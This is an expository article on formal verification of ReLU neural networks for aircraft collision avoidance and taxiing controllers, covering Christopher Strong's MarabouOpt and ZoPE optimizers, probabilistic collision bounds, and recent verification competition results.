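# Formal verification of neural networks for safety-critical systems in the work of Christopher A. Strong: what it can guarantee and where it stops

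## What it means to verify a neural network, and why it is costly

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. Engineers have proposed neural networks for tasks such as keeping aircraft apart in the air or steering them along a runway, where a wrong output can kill people. The usual ways of checking a network, simulation and adversarial attacks, can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Simulation covers only a finite number of situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, cite earlier certification work that ran a collision avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they point out that even this cannot rule out a faulty output between the tested points. Adversarial attacks are algorithms that search for inputs on which a network fails, often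 by following its gradient. They are more directed than simulation, but they may miss a failure by searching in the wrong place.

Christopher A. Strong worked on this problem in Stanford University's Department of Electrical Engineering. He is an author of five papers on it, all written with Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford's aeronautics department, and the lead author of the first two described here. *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces MarabouOpt, a program that computes a network's most extreme output instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021), published at the NASA Formal Methods conference in 2022, introduces an optimizer for networks with few inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field. *Generating Probabilistic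 Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a collision. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a controller that steers using camera images; its first three authors, including Strong, contributed equally. The Katz cited for ZoPE and the last two papers is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the Reluplex work.

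### Properties and verifiers

The five papers deal mainly with ReLU networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get z, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function max(0, z) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is active when it outputs z and inactive when it outputs zero. It behaves linearly in both states, so the network is piecewise linear, meaning that for any fixed set of active units it reduces to one linear function plus a constant.

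A property is a statement that every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y: x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where f is the function the network computes. For an image classifier, X could contain every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε, and Y every output in which the correct label has the highest score. A verifier is an algorithm that checks whether a property holds for a given network. It may report that the property holds, that it is violated (ideally with an input that violates it), or that the result is inconclusive.

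A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if it reports a violation only when there is one; Liu and colleagues also require that a complete verifier never answer "unknown". A verifier that is sound, complete and certain to terminate always answers correctly. Soundness matters most for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one raises false alarms. All the methods in the survey are sound as algorithms, but the programs that run them may not be. The Reluplex program, for example, used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Guy Katz and colleagues concede that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

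### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its developers had stored the logic as a lookup table from sensor measurements to advisories, but the table took more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to replace the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to shorten the lookup time. The 45 networks together need less than 3 MB. They come from an early prototype, and the Reluplex paper made them a benchmark.

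Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the remaining five variables as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

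Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft. For this property, X contains distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, nearly opposite headings, own-aircraft speeds of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speeds of at least 960 feet per second. Y contains all outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours of computation.

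Some properties did not hold. For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice contradicted the lookup table, a real fault that the developers planned to remove by retraining. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The property therefore needed correcting, which no verifier could have detected.

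### A network small enough to verify by hand

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one input and two hidden units. For x between −1 and 2, it satisfies the property y ≤ 1.5, because the output is 0 until x reaches 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there.

Interval arithmetic is the way to attempt a proof that takes the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one step at a time. If x lies in [−1, 2], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. Because 2 exceeds 1.5, this doesn't prove that the output stays below 1.5. An output of 2 would need ReLU(x) = 2 and ReLU(x − 1) = 0 together, and no single x gives both, but interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't track how the units are related. The interval [−1, 2] is an overapproximation, meaning that it contains every output that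 can occur and some that cannot. If the whole interval had been below 1.5, every real output would have been too.

One remedy is to split by the state of the units. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive:

- both inactive (x ≤ 0), where y = 0;
- ReLU(x) active and ReLU(x − 1) inactive (x between 0 and 1), where y = x;
- both active (x ≥ 1), where y = x − (x − 1) = 1;
- ReLU(x) inactive and ReLU(x − 1) active, which would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 and so cannot happen.

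In all three feasible cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. The other remedy halves the input interval wherever the bound is still too loose, rather than splitting the units into cases.

| Input interval | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | halve |
| [−1, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 0 | [0, 0.5] | proved |
| [0.5, 2] | [0.5, 2] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | halve |
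| [0.5, 1.25] | [0.5, 1.25] | [0, 0.25] | [0.25, 1.25] | proved |
| [1.25, 2] | [1.25, 2] | [0.25, 1] | [0.25, 1.75] | halve |
| [1.25, 1.625] | [1.25, 1.625] | [0.25, 0.625] | [0.625, 1.375] | proved |
| [1.625, 2] | [1.625, 2] | [0.625, 1] | [0.625, 1.375] | proved |

Four pieces cover the whole interval and complete the proof. The number of pieces needed depends on how close the bound being proved is to the output's true maximum. To the right of x = 1 the output is constant, yet a piece of width w still gets an upper bound of 1 + w. A proof of y ≤ 1.01 therefore needs pieces no wider than 0.01 there, and repeated halving never proves y ≤ 1, even though it is true. Splitting by units proves both bounds at once. With input splitting, the number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts makes 100,000 pieces, and doing the same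 to the 784 pixels of a small image makes 10^784.

### Four families of verifier

Practical verifiers combine techniques like these. The survey starts from three basic ideas: reachability, optimization and search. Verifiers usually pair search with one of the other two, so Strong and colleagues count four families in the optimization paper.

Reachability methods push the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the output set fits inside Y. Interval arithmetic is a crude example. ExactReach represents the set exactly, as a union of polytopes (flat-sided convex shapes) whose number grows exponentially with each layer. Ai2 approximates the set with fewer, looser shapes.

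Optimization methods write the network as a set of constraints and use a solver to search for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If none exists, the property holds. MIPVerify uses integer variables to encode the state of each ReLU exactly. Other methods loosen the constraints, which makes the problem easier to solve but the verifier incomplete.

Search with reachability divides the problem and bounds the output on each part. ReluVal, for instance, repeatedly bisects the input range, as in the table, but computes tighter bounds. Search with optimization usually divides the problem by the state of the units. Reluplex, the standard example, first solves a linear program that ignores the ReLU conditions. It then tries to repair the conditions that the solution violates, and splits on a unit only when repairs keep failing.

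The survey's experiments show how much computing time greater precision can take. On a network for handwritten digits with ten hidden layers of 20 units, interval arithmetic bounded every unit in 97 microseconds, while a method based on linear programming took 30 seconds but gave much tighter bounds. Liu and colleagues also tested verifiers on 150 robustness properties of larger digit networks, with a limit of 2,500 seconds per property, and measured the share of true properties each verifier proved. Verifiers that proved a high share tended to be slower by orders of magnitude, and Reluplex and ExactReach finished none of the 150.

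They then simplified an ACAS Xu property, that a distant intruder leads to "clear of conflict", by fixing three of the five inputs. Reluplex proved a simplified version in 2,911 seconds. ConvDual, an incomplete method, did so in less than a millisecond. MaxSens, also incomplete, took under half a second and wrongly reported a violation, while four complete methods (ExactReach, NSVerify, MIPVerify and Planet) timed out at 24 hours. These implementations were written for teaching and favor readability over speed, so the exact times mean little. Still, ConvDual's result shows that a loose bound is sometimes enough for a proof, though nobody knows beforehand whether it will be.

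### The worst case and the practical case

An activation pattern labels every ReLU unit in a network as active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2^n patterns. The two-unit example had four, one of them infeasible. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for a verifier to check one by one.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid the enumeration on some networks, but probably not on all of them. Guy Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems with no known algorithm that is fast in all cases. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard problem in this class, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". If true is 1 and false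 is 0, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, then 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied. An efficient complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

The original proof had gaps. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the extra units meant to keep them near 0 or 1 also allowed 0.5. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that, under a standard assumption about what randomized algorithms can do, the problem stays hard after small random changes to every weight,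 so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

So unless P = NP, every sound and complete verifier will be slow on some networks. This is a worst-case result, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The networks in the hardness proof have one input for every variable in the formula, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs. The number of inputs matters because each unit in the first layer switches state along a flat boundary in the input space, and 50 such boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. If every combination of on and off states were possible, 50 units would have about 10^15 combinations. Later layers can divide the regions further, but most combinations of unit states never occur.

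A verifier can also determine the state of many units without trying both possibilities. If the bounds show that a unit's sum stays positive throughout the region, the unit is active there and needs no split. Guy Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, tighter bounds determined the states of all the rest. Across the ten properties, the average depth of nested splits was between 21 and 69, far below 300. Checking one property still took 110 hours over 41 networks and timed out on four more. The check of another property, whose X covered nearly the whole range of possible encounters, never finished.

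Later verifiers are much faster on the same networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists typical ACAS Xu times of roughly one to thirty seconds per problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which still includes the networks among its benchmarks, gives the original times as ranging from seconds to days.

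## Computing a network's worst case: MarabouOpt and ZoPE

Yes-or-no verification checks a network against a limit that someone chose beforehand. A proof that a steering network never turns the wheel past 30 degrees doesn't show whether the sharpest turn is 29 degrees or 5. If the property fails, the counterexample shows one violation, but others may be far worse. Sometimes there is no natural limit to check, as when engineers want to know how close an obstacle can come before the controller turns the car. Incomplete verifiers can bound such quantities, but often too loosely to be useful. Strong and colleagues give the example of a steering angle known only to lie between −40 and 80 degrees.

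MarabouOpt solves two kinds of problem exactly. One is the output query, which finds the largest value of c·f(x) over all inputs x in a set X, where c is a list of weights on the network's outputs f(x). For an ACAS Xu network, c can subtract the score of a wrong advisory from the score of the right one. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so if the largest difference is positive, the network prefers the wrong advisory to the right one for some encounter in X.

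An input query is a search for the smallest change to a given input x₀ that causes a failure. The problem is to minimize ‖x − x₀‖∞, the largest change to any one component of the input, subject to f(x) ∈ Y, where Y here contains the bad outputs rather than the acceptable ones.

### One search instead of many

A user can answer both kinds of query with an ordinary verifier by bisection. Starting from an interval that must contain the maximum, the user checks whether the output can exceed the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the maximum, and repeats. Narrowing an interval of width 1 to a width of 10⁻⁴ takes 14 calls. Each call starts a new search that repeats much of the earlier work, and the last few calls test thresholds very close to the true maximum, where proofs tend to take the most computation.

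MarabouOpt does everything in one search. It extends Marabou, a verifier that uses the Reluplex algorithm, and searches over partial activation patterns, in which some ReLU units are fixed as active or inactive and the rest are undecided. For each partial pattern it solves a linear program that maximizes the objective under relaxed rules. An undecided unit whose weighted sum is z may output any value that is at least 0 and at least z, up to a known upper bound, instead of exactly max(0, z). The relaxed network can do everything the real one can and more, so its maximum is an upper bound on the real maximum for that pattern. MarabouOpt then does one of three things:

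- If the bound is below the best value found so far, it discards the pattern and everything under it.
- If the solution also obeys the real ReLU rules, it is the true optimum for that pattern, and MarabouOpt records it if it beats the best so far.
- Otherwise, MarabouOpt picks an undecided unit and splits the pattern in two, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

Once every unit is fixed, the linear program describes the network exactly, so the search must end. In a small example from the paper, the search makes two splits and finds a valid solution with a value of 9. A neighbouring branch has an upper bound of 7, so the search never explores it. The last branch has no solution, so the maximum is 9.

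Other families of verifier can make the same change. For MIPVerify, which encodes the network with integer variables, this only means adding an objective to the constraints, which the tool already supports. Exact reachability methods may do less work than before, because finding a maximum takes one linear program for each piece of the output set, while checking a property with several output constraints takes one per constraint for each piece.

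### The experiment

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with bisection using Marabou on 785 queries, allowing two hours of processor time for each. The ACAS Xu output queries used the input regions of the first four Reluplex properties, and the ACAS Xu input queries changed one of the five inputs at a time. The taxi networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a 128-pixel image, and the goal was to find the largest sideways distance a network could output when every pixel may change slightly. For the remaining queries, the goal was to find the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a handwritten MNIST digit as another chosen digit.

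| Query set | Queries | MarabouOpt | Bisection | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, input | 225 | 174 | 123 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu, output | 180 | 97 | 82 | 90 |
| Taxi, output | 180 | 126 | 120 | 180 |
| MNIST, input | 200 | 14 | 29 | 61 |
| All | 785 | 411 | 354 | 469 |

At least one program solved each of 522 queries, and none solved the other 263. MarabouOpt performed better than bisection on three of the four sets but worse on MNIST. The MNIST result surprised Strong and colleagues, who did not explain it.

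Neither MarabouOpt nor MIPVerify was better throughout. MIPVerify alone solved 86 queries and MarabouOpt alone solved 36. On the ACAS Xu output queries, MarabouOpt solved slightly more because MIPVerify ran out of time on some harder ones. But MIPVerify averaged about 13 seconds for each of these queries it solved, while MarabouOpt averaged more than ten minutes.

MIPVerify solved every query on the taxi networks, which have 128 inputs but at most 128 ReLU units, so a method that splits on units can work even when a network has many inputs. On the MNIST networks, which have up to 800 units in 20 layers, all three programs failed on most queries.

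When a program did finish, it gave more information than a yes-or-no check would have. On one MNIST network, MarabouOpt found that a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make the network misread one image. Another image needed a change of 0.048, about 12 grey levels out of 255, before the same network misread it as a 7. A yes-or-no check at 0.01 would have failed the first image and passed the second, without showing how close either was to that limit.

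Strong and colleagues also ran three gradient attacks on the output queries. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient to the edge of the input set. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the set after each one. L-BFGS also estimates how the gradient changes. The attacks' median times were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.35 seconds, respectively, though a fault in the L-BFGS code made a few of its runs far longer. The attacks often came near the true optimum, and L-BFGS came closest, but some gaps were large.

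The comparison covers only queries that an exact program had solved, so the size of the gaps on harder queries is unknown. An attack finds something the network really does, so its result is only a lower bound on the worst case.

### How ZoPE works

ZoPE (Zonotope Propagation with Eagerness) splits the input set instead of the units. "Eagerness" means that it spends little time bounding each piece before splitting again. It minimizes an objective, and a user who wants a maximum minimizes the negative. Starting from one box that holds all the allowed inputs, it repeats these steps:

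1. Take the box with the lowest lower bound and cut it in half along its widest input.
2. Run the network on the center of each half. The true minimum cannot be higher than the resulting value, so this gives an upper bound.
3. Push each half through the network as a zonotope and minimize the objective over the result, which gives a lower bound for that half.
4. Stop if the lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound differ by less than a tolerance, usually 10⁻⁴.

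The search never returns to a box whose lower bound exceeds the best value already found.

A zonotope is a set of points c + Gx where every entry of x lies between −1 and 1. The vector c is its center, and the columns of the matrix G, called generators, are the directions in which it extends. A unit that stays active or inactive over the whole zonotope causes no error. For a unit that could be either, the method adds a generator wide enough to cover the bend in the ReLU function. The final zonotope therefore overapproximates the outputs. It gets tighter as the boxes shrink, because fewer units can switch between active and inactive.

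The minimum of a linear objective a·z + b over a zonotope follows from a formula. Substituting z = c + Gx gives a·c + (Gᵀa)·x + b. Each entry of x can be chosen separately, and the best choice is −1 where the matching entry of Gᵀa is positive and +1 where it is negative. The minimum is therefore

a·c − ‖Gᵀa‖₁ + b,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The version of the paper that Strong and colleagues posted in May 2022 has a plus sign before the norm. That gives the maximum, and a search that used it as a lower bound could discard the box containing the true minimum.

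If a zonotope has center (2, 1) and generators (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the objective is z₁ − z₂, then a·c = 1 and Gᵀa = (1, 0), so the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic would use only the separate ranges, 0.5 to 3.5 for z₁ and 0.5 to 1.5 for z₂, and would put the difference between −1 and 3. The zonotope gives tighter bounds because the second generator moves both coordinates by the same amount and cancels out of the difference. Interval arithmetic lost this kind of relation in the two-unit example.

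### What ZoPE gained

Strong and colleagues tested ZoPE on the first four ACAS Xu properties against three verifiers, Marabou, nnenum and ERAN, with a limit of 300 seconds. On property 1, ZoPE was about 25 times as fast as the next best verifier. That property limits a single linear function of the outputs, so ZoPE can compute every bound with the formula. On properties 2 to 4, ZoPE was only competitive. For these, it has to check whether the outputs can enter a certain region, which often means solving a linear program at each step.

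Strong and colleagues ran every program on one processor core, although nnenum and ERAN normally use several. ERAN was also slower than they expected from its earlier competition results, and it sometimes stopped without an answer before the time limit. The 25-fold figure is therefore a better comparison of the algorithms than of the programs as people would normally run them.

A second test used 25 queries about the largest steering effort of a taxi controller joined to a network that generates its camera images from four inputs. Strong and colleagues compared ZoPE with a baseline they built themselves, following the approach of an existing verifier, RefineZono. The baseline divides two of the inputs into a grid and solves a mixed-integer program in each cell. It took 3,728 seconds in total with a 3 × 3 grid, 1,171 with 5 × 5, 1,610 with 10 × 10 and 2,473 with 15 × 15. A finer grid makes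 each program easier to solve but adds more programs, so an intermediate size was fastest. ZoPE took 13.5 seconds for all 25 queries, about 85 times faster than the baseline with its best grid.

ZoPE can also compute how much two networks' outputs can differ on the same input, which is useful when a small network is meant to replace a large one. It propagates a box of inputs through both networks and encloses each network's outputs in another box. If the two output boxes have centers c₁ and c₂ and half-widths r₁ and r₂ for some output, the networks can differ on that output by at most |c₁ − c₂| + r₁ + r₂. The bound doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input, so it starts out loose and tightens as the input boxes shrink.

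Strong and colleagues tried this on an image generator with four layers of 256 units and a compressed version with two layers of 128. The largest differences between their outputs, summed over 128 pixels, ranged from roughly 10 to 20 depending on the aircraft's position and heading. The researchers suggest retraining the smaller network where the difference is greatest. Measuring the average error on test data would not be guaranteed to find those places.

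ZoPE's third use is for two networks in series with a disturbance between them, such as an image generator that feeds a noisy image to a controller. Shrinking the input box does not shrink the noise, so the bound would stop improving. ZoPE therefore solves a full optimization problem over the second network at every step, which Strong and colleagues expected to become slow as the noise or the second network grows.

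### Why the number of inputs matters

ZoPE is fast because these networks have only four or five inputs. It does not use a uniform grid, and it discards many boxes early, but halving a box along every input still produces 32 smaller boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 3 × 10³⁸ for the 128 pixels of a taxi image.

Strong and colleagues expected ZoPE to scale poorly to high dimensions. They also named the "often prohibitive growth of the runtime" with input dimension, depth and width as a significant challenge for ZoPE and other exact optimizers. Depth and width matter even with few inputs, because every undecided unit loosens the bound and forces more splits. MarabouOpt avoids splitting the inputs, but Strong and colleagues observed that its running time grew exponentially as networks got larger.

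### Scale in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have since become much faster on the networks that Strong and colleagues used. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results on 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The competition also included a version of the taxi controller joined to its four-input image generator, and six of the seven programs solved all 60 queries about it.

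Most of the best verification programs now push linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and use branch and bound where the bounds are too loose. ZoPE has the same overall structure but uses zonotopes instead of linear bounds.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, compared with 13,000 parameters and five inputs for an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about VGG16 but only 125 of 200 about two small vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each, though the α,β-CROWN team had removed the easiest queries from the transformer set beforehand.

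The size of the input set matters too. The transformer queries let each pixel change by at most 1/255 around one photograph, so a proof covers only that photograph and those small changes to it. An ACAS Xu property can cover a large share of all possible encounters. A verifier that succeeds on a network with thousands of inputs may still be unable to cover all the images a camera might produce.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists thirteen programs. α,β-CROWN is again in first place, and VGG16 is still the largest network. The 2026 edition introduced a new version of the standard format for writing properties. The new version can describe several networks at once, so users can now use it to state comparisons like the ones ZoPE makes between an original and a compressed network. But the competition still scores yes-or-no answers, so its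 results measure progress on optimization only indirectly.

For optimization over large networks, some researchers have given up the guarantee. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, say exact methods are often too slow and propose a search that follows the gradient. When progress stalls, the search restarts from a slightly altered copy of the best solution found. It has an advantage on larger networks because earlier local searches solve a linear or mixed-integer program at every step. Despite the title, the experiments used networks with random initial weights, so the results may not carry over to trained ones.

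### When a verifier's answer is wrong

Rounding can undermine sound algorithms in programs other than Reluplex, too. Proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

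They therefore scored the competition twice. One rule accepted a counterexample only if rerunning it showed an exact violation of the property, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. In the main track, 62 answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample under the exact rule, and 495 under the tolerant rule. Most came from SobolBox, a program that relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound. Without it, the totals were 7 and 58.

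The choice of rule could reverse a ranking. On a set of 200 queries about image classifiers, the program NNV reported 190 proofs and came first under the exact rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. Some of these errors may come from NNV's statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Some of the proofs were certainly wrong. Every property in the SoundnessBench benchmark has a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is false. NeuralSAT "proved" 12 of the 50 properties and CORA "proved" 18, and the exact rule scored all 30 as correct. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in every case, though its team had designed the benchmark.

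A tolerance also changes the property being checked. A property can hold exactly but fail when the limits are slightly wider, so two contradictory answers can both be right. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed set. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the program still earns full points, but the organizers do not use the result to penalize a program that reported a proof. They acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds, so cases very close to the limit remain uncertain. For an aircraft system, engineers could avoid much of this problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, provided the margin exceeds the possible rounding error.

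A margin does not protect against bugs, and users have to trust a lot of code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the program that placed second in 2026, over two months. Kaulen and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring each verifier to output a proof whenever it reports that a property holds. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, so users would depend less on the verifier's own code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

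## Bounding the probability of a collision

Each property in the Reluplex paper concerns the advice a network gives at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation in which the network gives the next. Sydney Katz and colleagues object that properties chosen by a designer leave out this feedback. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) gives an example. To prevent collisions, a designer might require the aircraft to descend whenever the intruder is above it and both are in level flight. A network could obey this rule for one second and then advise a climb without violating it, because the aircraft would no longer be level.

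Hand-written properties are still the usual test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses the original ten for the ACAS Xu networks. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) searched backwards in time from unsafe states and found that the networks are unsafe in closed loop, where their advice steers the aircraft and so determines their next inputs.

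Engineers can also derive the properties from a model of how the aircraft move. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) gives each advisory "safeable" regions where even the worst trajectory that follows from the advisory could still end safely. A verifier can then check whether the network ever gives an advisory outside its safeable regions. Katz and colleagues point out that this check may flag situations that an aircraft following the network's advice would never enter.

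### Reachability without probabilities

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) tracked whole sequences of advisories. The test system was VerticalCAS, an open-source program loosely modelled on the vertical logic of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Once a second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically.

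Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters with a level-flying intruder into 653,600 cells and used ReluVal to list every advisory the networks could give in each one. Starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, they worked out second by second which cells the aircraft could occupy. If the aircraft can never reach a near midair collision (NMAC) cell, the networks are safe under the assumed dynamics.

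This analysis counts a cell as reachable if the aircraft can get there "with any probability, no matter how small". Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to assume that pilots follow advisories closely. The proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from its expected value by up to 5 ft/s², which left a vertical separation of 101 feet when horizontal separation was lost. At 6 ft/s² the vertical separation could fall to 12 feet and the proof failed, though the failure may have come from overapproximation rather than real danger. The expected acceleration for a climb is at least 12.2 ft/s², so a pilot who briefly descends when told to climb is far outside these limits.

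A worst-case analysis can also suggest much more danger than typical encounters involve. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, tested a small network against an intruder that tries to intercept the aircraft. In 185,000 cells, the choice of action determined whether the aircraft could still guarantee its escape. They proved the network safe in only 21,400 of these cells, and more than 90 percent of the others contained a counterexample. But only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled encounters entered any of the 185,000 cells.

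### From cells to a probability

Katz and colleagues also divide the states into cells, but they compute an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from each one. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. For each cell c, a verifier supplies A_c, the set of actions the network might take somewhere in the cell. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe region gets a probability of 1. Every other cell starts at 0, and the program repeatedly updates it by the rule

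Pr(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ T(c′ | c, a) Pr(c′),

where the sum runs over all cells c′ and T(c′ | c, a) is the probability of moving from c to c′ after action a. Each action has a few possible outcomes with known probabilities. Different points in one cell may land in different cells after the same outcome, so T gives that outcome's whole probability to the landing cell with the highest current value. The updates continue until the values stop changing.

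In VerticalCAS, the time to loss of horizontal separation falls by one second at every step. The values at one second therefore depend on those at zero, the values at two seconds depend on those at one, and so on up to 40 seconds.

The result is an upper bound on the collision probability from every state in the cell. Suppose the values of all possible next cells are already upper bounds. From any state in c, the network takes some action in A_c, and each outcome leads to a cell whose value is no higher than the one used in the sum. The sum for that action is therefore at least the true probability, and the maximum over all actions in A_c is at least that sum. The unsafe cells start with a correct bound of 1, so the same argument applies to each earlier second in turn.

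Katz and colleagues explain the update with an agent that has to avoid a pit on slippery ground. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Suppose the worst cells that the agent could reach have values of 0.02 upwards, 0.13 downwards, 0 to the left and 0.13 to the right. Then:

- "up" gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.040;
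- "right" gives 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.106.

If the network could choose either action somewhere in the cell, the cell gets 0.106.

### Why the bound can be too high

The cell gets 0.106 even if the network chooses "right" only in one small corner. Katz and colleagues call this "policy overapproximation error" and reduce it with adaptive verification, which starts with one cell that covers all the inputs and splits any cell with more than one possible action, down to a minimum size. Cells stay large where the network always gives the same advice and become small along the boundaries between advisories.

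Calls to the verifier take most of the time, so the program first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If two corners give different advisories, the cell allows both, and the program can split it without calling the verifier. It splits only along the inputs for which neighbouring corners disagree. On the full VerticalCAS problem, this method took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds for splitting along every input and an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid. Like ZoPE, it suits only controllers with few inputs.

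The other error arises even when a cell allows just one action. The calculation assumes that every point in the cell moves to the worst place any of them could reach, and it repeats this assumption at the next step. In the slippery world, a downward slip might land in cells with values anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13, but the calculation always uses 0.13. When this spread exceeds a chosen threshold, the program splits the cell. Each part can then land only in a smaller area, which usually overlaps fewer cells.

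The program also compares the values of the possible actions. In the example these are 0.040 and 0.106, a difference of 0.066. If the threshold is below that difference, the program splits the cell and runs the verifier again on the parts. It makes both checks while computing the probabilities, so it adds detail mainly where the estimated risk changes sharply.

### The VerticalCAS results

Katz and colleagues analyzed nine VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLU units and four inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, and the time until horizontal separation falls below 500 feet.

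They first fixed the intruder's vertical rate at a descent of 90 feet per second, because the early estimates had been least accurate at high vertical rates. The table gives the highest bound for any cell 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation. They used adaptive verification for every row.

| Further splitting | Cells | Time (seconds) | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
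| Landing spread above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Landing spread above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Landing spread above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
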